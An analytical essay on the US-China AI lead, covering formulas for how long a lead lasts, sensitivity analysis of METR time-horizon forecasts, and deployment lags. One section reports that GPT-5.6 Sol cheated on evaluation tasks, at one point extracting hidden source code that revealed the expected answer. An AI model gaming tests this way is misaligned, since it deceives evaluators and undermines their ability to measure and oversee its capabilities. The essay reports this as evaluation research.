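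The result changes if the follower has been learning from the leader and slows down when the leader does. If the follower slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed, the lead lasts *L* / (*s* − *r*) months. At *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, an 8-month lead lasts about 27 months, and the leader gains about 13 months of delay.

| Lead at the start | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
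|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 0.75 | 1 | 32 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.8 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27 months | 13 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | No limit | No limit |

The follower's speed has a *switching value*, meaning a value at which the conclusion reverses. With an eight-month lead and the leader at half speed, the delay reaches a year only if the follower drops to about 0.83 of its old speed or lower. A two-year delay requires about 0.67 or lower. Two negotiators could agree exactly on the lead and still disagree about whether it is long enough for a one-year delay, because one expects the follower to run at 0.9 of its old speed and the other expects 0.7.

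The formula also assumes that the two countries started at equal speeds. If American laboratories had recently been moving twice as fast as Chinese ones, halving the American speed would only stop the lead from growing. The lead used in the formula must be the forward-looking one, which testers seldom publish.

### Whether the follower would slow down too

The most detailed attempt to answer this is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories can distil American models, buy datasets for a fraction of what American laboratories paid months earlier, and copy methods others have already shown to work.

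ChinaTalk takes its main figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had earlier made a similar estimate, that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth a lead of one to two years. It concluded that the costs of AI safety were too small to decide the race.

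From this, ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to do AI research, would take away a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. If companies kept building at the same speed but held finished models back for longer, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for something to copy. The United States could then regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the same group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

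However, the 13-month estimate doesn't give a value for *s*. It describes how far behind China would be if it had never been able to follow, but is little help in estimating how quickly China would slow down once there was less to follow. The slowdown would probably grow as the gap closed, since a laboratory that has caught up has nobody to copy, so a constant 0.8 may be too low at the beginning and too high at the end.

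Events in late 2026 suggest that the follower's speed depends on American inputs. Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release were as big a step as before, Moonshot would advance at half its current speed or less.

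These are anonymous accounts of two companies. They also describe what happens when the United States cuts off chips and model outputs, not what would happen if it slowed its own laboratories and left access alone. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects blocks on distillation to affect the smaller updates between flagships fairly soon, and limits on computing power to matter more for training the flagships themselves. Larger companies have more protection. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably built up big stocks of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A single value of *s* for "China" leaves out these differences, and the relevant speed is that of whichever laboratory would catch up first.

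### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, objects that people who want a bigger lead before slowing down never say how big. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, no one seemed to have a clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, she thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. But any lead could be larger, so a government following that rule would never have a large enough lead to slow down. She warns that "get ahead first" will become a "permanent cudgel" against regulating the pace of AI.

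Qian attributes much of this to anxiety. China has trailed in tests for the past year, yet people keep finding other reasons to think it is about to win. She argues that several of these reasons would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese talent isn't returning home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

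Her complaint is fair, though Amodei's target makes an answer possible. If the aim is one to two years of delay and China doesn't slow at all, the United States needs a lead of 12 to 24 months, plus any margin it wants left at the end. If the United States runs at half speed and China at 0.8, a lead of about 7 to 14 months would be enough. A negotiator who stated one of these numbers would at least give the other side a specific claim to dispute.

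Besides fearing a longer race, a government may want a margin because it is unsure how large its lead is. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, this leaves room to slow, because if only coming first matters, a country that is eight months ahead can delay by seven months and still win. His opposition to slowing down needs a further premise, such as that the lead may be shorter than it looks. That worry is reasonable, since Epoch AI's estimates of the gap have ranged from 4 to 14 months. A government determined not to come second would have to plan for a four-month lead, and could safely delay only by less than that.

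### Widening the lead first

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, each wrote an assessment in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (McGuire, Horowitz and Brandt, 2026). All three agreed that American models were still ahead, and McGuire and Brandt both put the lead at about seven months, but their recommendations differed.

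McGuire read V4 as a sign that export controls were working. He pointed out that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and he favoured closing the remaining loopholes to open a lead "measured in years, not months". Brandt stressed distillation and suggested sanctioning companies that practise it, adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and campaigning for other countries to treat it as industrial espionage.

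Horowitz argued that a country gains power from AI by putting good-enough models to use quickly, so he thought the performance gap was the wrong thing to look at. If he is right, a few extra months at the frontier may be worth less than faster adoption. V4 cost at most a quarter as much as its American competitors, and Chinese models already had more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones.

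V4's test scores can't show which of them is right, because McGuire's claim is about how long the lead would have been without export controls, which nobody can test. An opponent of the controls could say that DeepSeek got within seven months despite them. McGuire would reply that it did so with smuggled chips, which American officials say DeepSeek used. None of the three discussed whether AI development itself had become dangerous, so a reader who shares Amodei's fears could accept everything they wrote about the lead and still want to give up some of it.

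There is a good case for widening the lead before using it to delay. A longer lead allows a longer delay and leaves more room for error if the estimate is wrong. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI, and that their task now is largely to avoid wasting the advantage they already have.

But widening the lead takes time. If controls cut the follower to half speed while the leader runs at full speed, the lead grows by half a month each month. A lead of 8 months takes 8 months to reach 12, and 32 months to reach 24. Meanwhile, the leader is moving at full speed towards the capabilities that Amodei expects to become dangerous within 6 to 12 months. And if the follower has dropped to half speed, the leader could immediately halve its speed too and stay just as far ahead.

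So the demand to widen the lead first needs another reason to wait. One possible reason is that the follower's slowdown won't last. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, a larger lead now would offer protection later. But the same possibility gives the United States a reason to slow while Chinese laboratories are short of chips, because it would lose less of its lead by slowing now than by slowing after they recover.

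Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions what the lead would be for. He asks which capabilities it covers, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a problem for anyone who wants to race for the sake of the lead, because AI that powerful would make the lead most valuable but also be the hardest to control.

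### Slowing only by agreement

A leader that slows down alone eventually loses its lead. If both sides agree to run at half speed, the follower never catches up, so they can delay a dangerous capability for a year or two even if the lead is only a month. The length of the lead then matters mainly as insurance against cheating. If the United States kept to half speed while China promised the same but secretly ran at 80% of full speed, an eight-month lead would give the United States about 27 months to find out before China drew level. If China didn't slow at all, the United States would have 16 months.

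China has less reason to favor an equal slowdown. If both countries halved their speed, the ground that China now covers in eight months would take it 16, so the American lead as testers measure it would double. Keeping the lead at eight months would require the United States to slow down more than China for a time. A clause requiring an equal pace would therefore impose different obligations from one requiring an unchanged lead, and a Chinese negotiator might well ask for something in return for accepting an equal pace, such as access to chips.

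China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet advocates restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Amodei could answer that the restrictions protect the United States until there is an agreement it can verify. Whether they would also make China more or less willing to sign one depends on how Beijing responds to pressure, and a more accurate figure for the lead wouldn't help much in predicting that.

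The table sets out the premises behind each demand and marks which are empirical and which are judgements of value or risk.

| Question | Premise | Demand it supports | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a lead worth? | A few months' lead in models gives a decisive advantage | Widen the lead first | Empirical, but hard to test in advance |
| What is a lead worth? | Part of that advantage is a fair price for safer systems | Slow down now | Judgement of value |
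| Does it last? | The follower slows when the leader does | Slow down now | Empirical |
| Does it last? | Tighter controls would hold the follower back, but perhaps not for long | Widen the lead first, or slow down while they work | Empirical |
| Does the rival reciprocate? | China won't slow, whatever the United States does | Widen the lead first | Empirical: a forecast of behaviour |
| Does the rival reciprocate? | China would slow if the United States were bound too | Slow only by agreement | Empirical: a forecast of behaviour |
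| Does the rival reciprocate? | The chance that China cheats is low enough to accept | Slow only by agreement | The chance is empirical; how much to accept is a judgement of risk |
| How bad is racing? | AI systems could cause a catastrophe within about a year | Slow down now | Partly empirical, partly a judgement of risk |
| How bad is racing? | Coming second to China would be worse than the added risk of an accident | Widen the lead first | Judgement of value and risk |

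## How forecast dates depend on their inputs

Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on when groups of AI agents could do enormous damage, as well as on the United States' lead. If they could do it within 6 to 12 months, the United States has to use its lead now, but if that is four more years away, the country has time to widen the lead first. Two forecasters can start from the same test results and reach opposite conclusions about which to do.

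Many forecasts build on the work of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If horizons keep doubling at a constant pace, the date at which they reach any given length follows from three inputs:

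months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times as long, and log₂(125) is just under 7. (Doubling 16 seven times gives 2,048.)

Sixteen hours is a reasonable starting point because METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR added the warning along with its result of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

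The doubling time is harder to choose. In January, METR (2026) published three estimates, each starting the trend in a different year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a rounder figure of four months. The forecasts below start from April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, because METR plots horizons against release dates.

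| Trend | Doubling time | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 20 | December 2027 |
| Rounded figure | 4 months | 28 | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 30 | October 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 45 | January 2030 |

A trend fitted only to recent models reflects how laboratories train models today, but METR's January figures include only 11 models that were the best of their time, and a trend that starts in 2024 uses fewer still. A trend fitted to a longer period uses more data, but some of it comes from models that could barely write a paragraph.

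The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models hadn't changed, but the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The steeper trend moves the 2,000-hour date about eight months earlier.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

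METR has each model attempt every task several times and compares its success rate with the time the task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. σ is the function CAISI uses for its scores, with task length in place of difficulty. The 80% horizon can be calculated from the same two fitted numbers, *h* and *β*, as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a steepness of 0.85 therefore has an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours.

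Better results can lower the time horizon estimated from this curve. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

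METR also corrected a mistake that month by removing a penalty on steep curves from its method, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Other uncertainties are larger. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It thinks about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to a little over 7 hours, mostly because the model did so well on a handful of machine-learning problems. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). One of the original paper's main authors complained in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

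Errors in the horizon shift the forecast date relatively little because the formula uses the horizon's logarithm. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon estimate that is 20% too high makes the date only about one month too early. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the date moves later by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect when the target is many doublings away, because it is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the target.

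In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A large systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the forecast date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence that noisy human times aren't distorting the trend much, though ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people. The check also doesn't help in choosing between doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

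### Changing one input at a time

*One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis* means changing one input while keeping the others at their baseline values, and seeing how much the result changes. The baseline values here are a start of 16 hours, a target of 2,000 hours and a doubling time of four months.

| Change from the baseline | Doublings needed | Months to target | Still the same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
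| None | 7.0 | 28 | Yes |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 7.0 | 20 | Yes |
| Doubling time of 196 days | 7.0 | 45 | Yes |
| Present horizon 20% lower | 7.3 | 29 | Yes |
| 80% success, starting from 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 37 | No: more reliable models |
| Target of three work-years | 8.6 | 34 | No: longer tasks |
| Target of one work-month (160 hours) | 3.3 | 13 | No: shorter tasks |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, starting from 2.2 hours | 9.8 | 39 | No: different work |

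Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date about nine months later. Two people who agree about everything METR has measured will therefore give different dates if one needs a model to finish year-long projects reliably and the other would be alarmed if it finished half of them. Shortening the target task from three work-years to one makes the date about six months earlier.

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers research tasks inside the company. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these points gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two in October, which is a doubling time of about five months. The 2.2 hours in the table is a rough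 figure because each curve is fitted to only two points.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, where tasks are messier. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, similarly objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed too few people, from too narrow a group.

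METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so the two sides disagree more about what the measurements imply than about the measurements themselves. If the horizon for messy work is lower but doubles just as fast, the forecast date is about 11 months later. Naam's observation about the 80% horizon is the more serious objection, because a slower trend would delay the date much more.

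### The scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon under two other rules.

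| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Months to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30 | December 2028 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 19 | January 2028 |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Under 12 | June 2027 or earlier |

With a four-month doubling time, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the forecast date by about 18 months. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, or nearly six work-years. If that figure were correct, the model would already have passed the target.

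One can defend the standard rule on the grounds that a model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the work. Someone worried about cyberattacks might reply that finding a way around the test is itself a dangerous skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not far beyond its best rivals.

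### Changing several inputs together

*Joint sensitivity analysis* varies two or more inputs at once. The next table gives the months from June 2026 until a 2,000-hour horizon for each combination of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and the doubling time.

| Present horizon | 89 days | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 22 | 30 | 48 |
| 71 hours | 14 | 19 | 31 |
| 270 hours | 8 | 12 | 19 |

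Changing one input at a time from the middle cell gives dates 12 to 31 months away. Changing both gives dates 8 to 48 months away, from early 2027 to mid-2030. The scoring rule matters more when progress is slow, because each extra doubling takes longer. It moves the date by 13 months at the fastest doubling time and by almost 30 months at the slowest.

Some of these combinations make little sense. If METR counted cheating as success, the newest point on its chart would rise and the recent trend would become steeper, so 270 hours doesn't fit well with a doubling time of 196 days. Forecasters usually handle such links between inputs by simulation, drawing thousands of sets of inputs from probability distributions that reflect them and reporting the spread of dates.

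METR's March analysis contains a small example of inputs that interact. Correcting for noise in the human times lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% when METR used all the tasks, but by only 26% when it used just the private ones. Correcting for noise and using just the private tasks gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Measuring the effect of each change separately and multiplying the two would have given about 4 hours 36 minutes.

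A negotiator often doesn't need the whole spread, only whether it crosses a line that matters for the decision. That is the use of a switching value. Imagine a government that will sign a two-year pacing agreement only if a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would otherwise arrive within those two years. The baseline forecast is 28 months, so it declines. The answer reverses if any one of these is true:

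- The doubling time is about 105 days or less.
- The present horizon is 31 hours or more.
- The worrying horizon is about 1,000 hours or less, half a work-year.

METR's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which is below the first switching value. Its confidence interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and even the lower end is slightly above that value. The two sides would therefore make more progress by debating which window is the better guide than by debating the 20% correction, which couldn't change the answer.

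Switching values calculated one at a time can make a decision look more robust than it is. Changing only the present horizon to 23 hours puts the forecast date about 26 months away, as does changing only the doubling time to 3.7 months. Making both changes brings the date to just under 24 months, in which case the government should sign.

### Where constant doubling fails

In March 2026, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Getting from 30 hours to 2,000 takes six doublings, so METR could not test six of the seven doublings in the example. Testers also can't make a year-long task by stringing short ones together. METR points out that each step in a truly long task depends on what came before, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are just a one-hour task done a thousand times.

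METR has since started to fill the gap with new measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks could still raise the measured horizon of the best models, and each doubling of the starting horizon would bring the forecast date four months closer at the baseline pace.

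Increasing task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier of these two advances between March 2023 (GPT-4) and December 2024 (o1), so trends that include this period may overstate the pace of progress.

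However, this probably doesn't explain away the recent pace. By Lee's figures, the horizon went from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 fourteen months later, doubling every 3.4 months over the harder part of the range. Using the ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 instead gives a doubling time of 2 to 5 months.

The doubling time itself may change. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the model reaches 2,000 hours in 21 months instead of 28, and if each takes 10% longer, it needs 38. The first curve is *superexponential*. The time for all its future doublings adds up to 40 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite. The choice of target matters much less on this curve, where moving it from one work-year to three adds only three months.

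METR says on its time-horizon page that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which is also superexponential. Newer evidence points to acceleration. On 5 November 2026, METR published results from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If time horizons sped up in proportion, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months and the target would be 15 months away. This calculation may count the same acceleration twice, because the four-month figure already includes some of the recent models.

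The finding depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. The internal models rule out that reading. A government without access to those models could honestly forecast a later date than one with access.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. This input matters because a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups, while one from a single good idea may fade. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

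### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised its prediction that AI would pass the human level around the middle of 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, because coding agents would speed up AI research. One version of the group's timelines model used a superexponential curve. In a critique that year, the blogger titotal argued that the evidence didn't justify the curve.

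Early results supported the critics. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the curve with METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5. The curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes the following February.

In December 2025 the group released a new model with dates about four years later. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), its representative dates are May 2031 for a system that automates nearly all software development and July 2034 for superintelligence. The old model relied heavily on AI improving itself without limit, while the new one allows for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The dates moved mainly because the group changed its assumptions about what would hold AI back.

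Less than a year later, the dates moved again. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's response to METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, went from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also think it will probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one observed. If METR is right, the group says, AI is now speeding up research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

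Critics in 2025 were right that horizons then fell far short of the curve, but this doesn't settle whether AI research will accelerate in 2027. thezvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people who changed their minds because of one report should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the same acceleration.

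### Disagreement about the event

Forecasters can also give different dates because they are forecasting different events. Besides a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project forecasts a system that can automate all white-collar work. Its members put the chance of such a system arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, as thezvi reports. Other people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers.

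A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one of those workers' jobs. METR's time horizons measure something even narrower, since its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's original study provided little information about AGI.

A forecast of AGI in 2050 is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. AGI is a broader milestone, which explains at most part of the gap. METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the worst occupation started with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's, it would need ten more doublings to catch up, or about 40 months at the baseline pace. Even on METR's slowest trend, a model that started at 16 hours in 2026 would have a horizon of more than 200 billion work-years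 by 2050, which is longer than any task. Someone who forecasts 2050 must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, think that other occupations won't follow it, or doubt that success on test tasks ever adds up to doing a whole job.

Negotiators can separate the two kinds of disagreement by first agreeing on the event to forecast. If an American official says 2027 and a Chinese official says 2035, both could estimate when a model will complete half of a stated set of 160-hour software tasks. If their new dates are close, they had been forecasting different events. Otherwise, they can compare the starting horizons and doubling times they assumed. They also have to specify whether the date is when a system exists or when it has some effect in the world, which may be years later.

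Forecasts used in a pacing negotiation also need to state whether they assume a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so it applies if the talks fail. An official who uses it to argue that an agreement would come too late has left out the agreement's effect on the date.

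## How deployment lags change who gains from a lead

The length of the deployment lag can decide which side benefits from a lead, so anyone who gives a figure for it has to define when the lag starts and ends. It starts when a model can first do a task at a specified success rate, and it ends when a specified effect occurs. "The armed forces use it" is too vague an endpoint, because one unit may try a tool years before a whole navy relies on it.

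To deploy an AI system, an organisation has to buy or build it (procurement), connect it to existing data and software (integration), and change who does what (reorganisation). It also needs enough computing power for everyone who will use the system, and may need a regulator's approval. Some steps can overlap. If procurement takes 6 months, integration 8, reorganisation 14 and approval 8, the lag is 36 months when they run one after another, but 28 if approval and reorganisation start together.

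The lag depends heavily on the effect. Security engineers can use a better bug-finding model as soon as they have access to it. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026, the month Claude Mythos Preview launched, than in all of 2025. That is a lag of weeks at most. A rise in national productivity requires thousands of companies to go through all the steps, so the same model could take many years to produce one.

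### Which side gets the effect first

Suppose that A reaches a capability *g* months before B, and that their lags are *D*_A and *D*_B months. A's lead in the effect is then

lead in effect = *g* + *D*_B − *D*_A

A gets the effect first only if its deployment lag exceeds B's by less than A's capability lead, *g*. If A leads by eight months but has a lag of 36 months to B's 24, B gets the effect four months before A. The switching value for A's lag is 32 months, at which both would get the effect at the same time.

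| A's lag | B's lag | Who gets the effect first, if A leads by 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 24 months | B, by 4 months |
| 32 months | 24 months | Neither |
| 36 months | 36 months | A, by 8 months |
| 36 months | 48 months | A, by 20 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | A, by 2 months |

With equal lags, A keeps its eight-month lead, but the lead may not be worth much. If the effect is a 10% rise in productivity that each country achieves steadily over ten years, A's productivity is ahead by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the advantage disappears once B has achieved the full rise. If the effect is instead the ability to break into almost any network, eight months without a rival could decide a war.

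Long lags also make the order harder to predict. If forecasters typically misjudge each of two 36-month lags by 9 months, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, A has only about a 74% chance of being first. If both lags are 4 months and the typical error is 1 month, A is almost certain to be first.

The formula treats each country as if it could use only its own models, which isn't true of much commercial work. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When companies in both countries can use the same model, *g* is zero for that use and only the lags matter.

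### The dispute between Anthropic and Jeffrey Ding

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and the balance of power. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces.

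The second scenario resembles the case in which B comes first, so Anthropic accepts that faster adoption can outweigh a lead in models. It still ranks model quality above adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability, partly because it expects militaries to deploy new abilities quickly. It says that a government whose model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms can field that ability "in weeks, not years".

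Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized this claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. For a book on technology and great powers, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. He thinks AI may not affect national power for ten years or more. He points out that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development and testing cycles have shrunk to weeks. He also thinks people have overhyped AI's role in drones.

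Ding and Anthropic are partly estimating how long different effects take. An army could install a new targeting model on drones it already flies within weeks, even if the country's overall military power took a decade to change. The history of electricity is good evidence about whole economies and armies, but weaker evidence about cyberattacks, which need few people and no factories. Ding responds that AI may help cyber defenders as much as attackers. He notes that the Firefox work also showed that many of the developer's systems were already fairly well protected.

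Anthropic and Ding also disagree about which country has the longer lag. Anthropic worries that China will adopt AI faster. Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy. He also finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its armed forces and industry. If China's lag were a year longer than America's, an eight-month American lead in models would become a 20-month lead in deployment. So on Ding's view, the United States has less to fear from a narrow gap between models.

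### What a short lead would be worth

Two people can also agree on when the capability arrives but disagree about how quickly the world changes afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, makes this point in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence). She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into each calendar year.

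On the "fast" view, AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within months, then quickly develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, this self-improvement also requires automated factories and other physical work, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could wipe out humanity expect research to go only modestly faster, or no faster.

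If A's technology advances at *r* times the old pace for eight months while B's continues at the old pace, A gains 8 × (*r* − 1) months of technology on B. That is four months if *r* = 1.5, six years if *r* = 10, and about 200 years if *r* = 300. Cotra thinks a country whose six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons could probably impose its will on everyone else. A negotiator who expects *r* to be 1.5 could accept the same date and the same AI lead but see little reason to make large concessions over either.

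### How lags affect the case for chip controls

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, academics and company representatives about how widely the United States should share its AI technology. He sorted their answers into three strategies, including *control* and *diffusion*. Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. They often expect sudden breakthroughs soon, in which case delaying a rival even briefly may be useful. Supporters of diffusion want to sell American technology widely. Some of them expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, so they care less about who gets an invention first than about who uses it across the economy. They point to Britain's export controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British companies.

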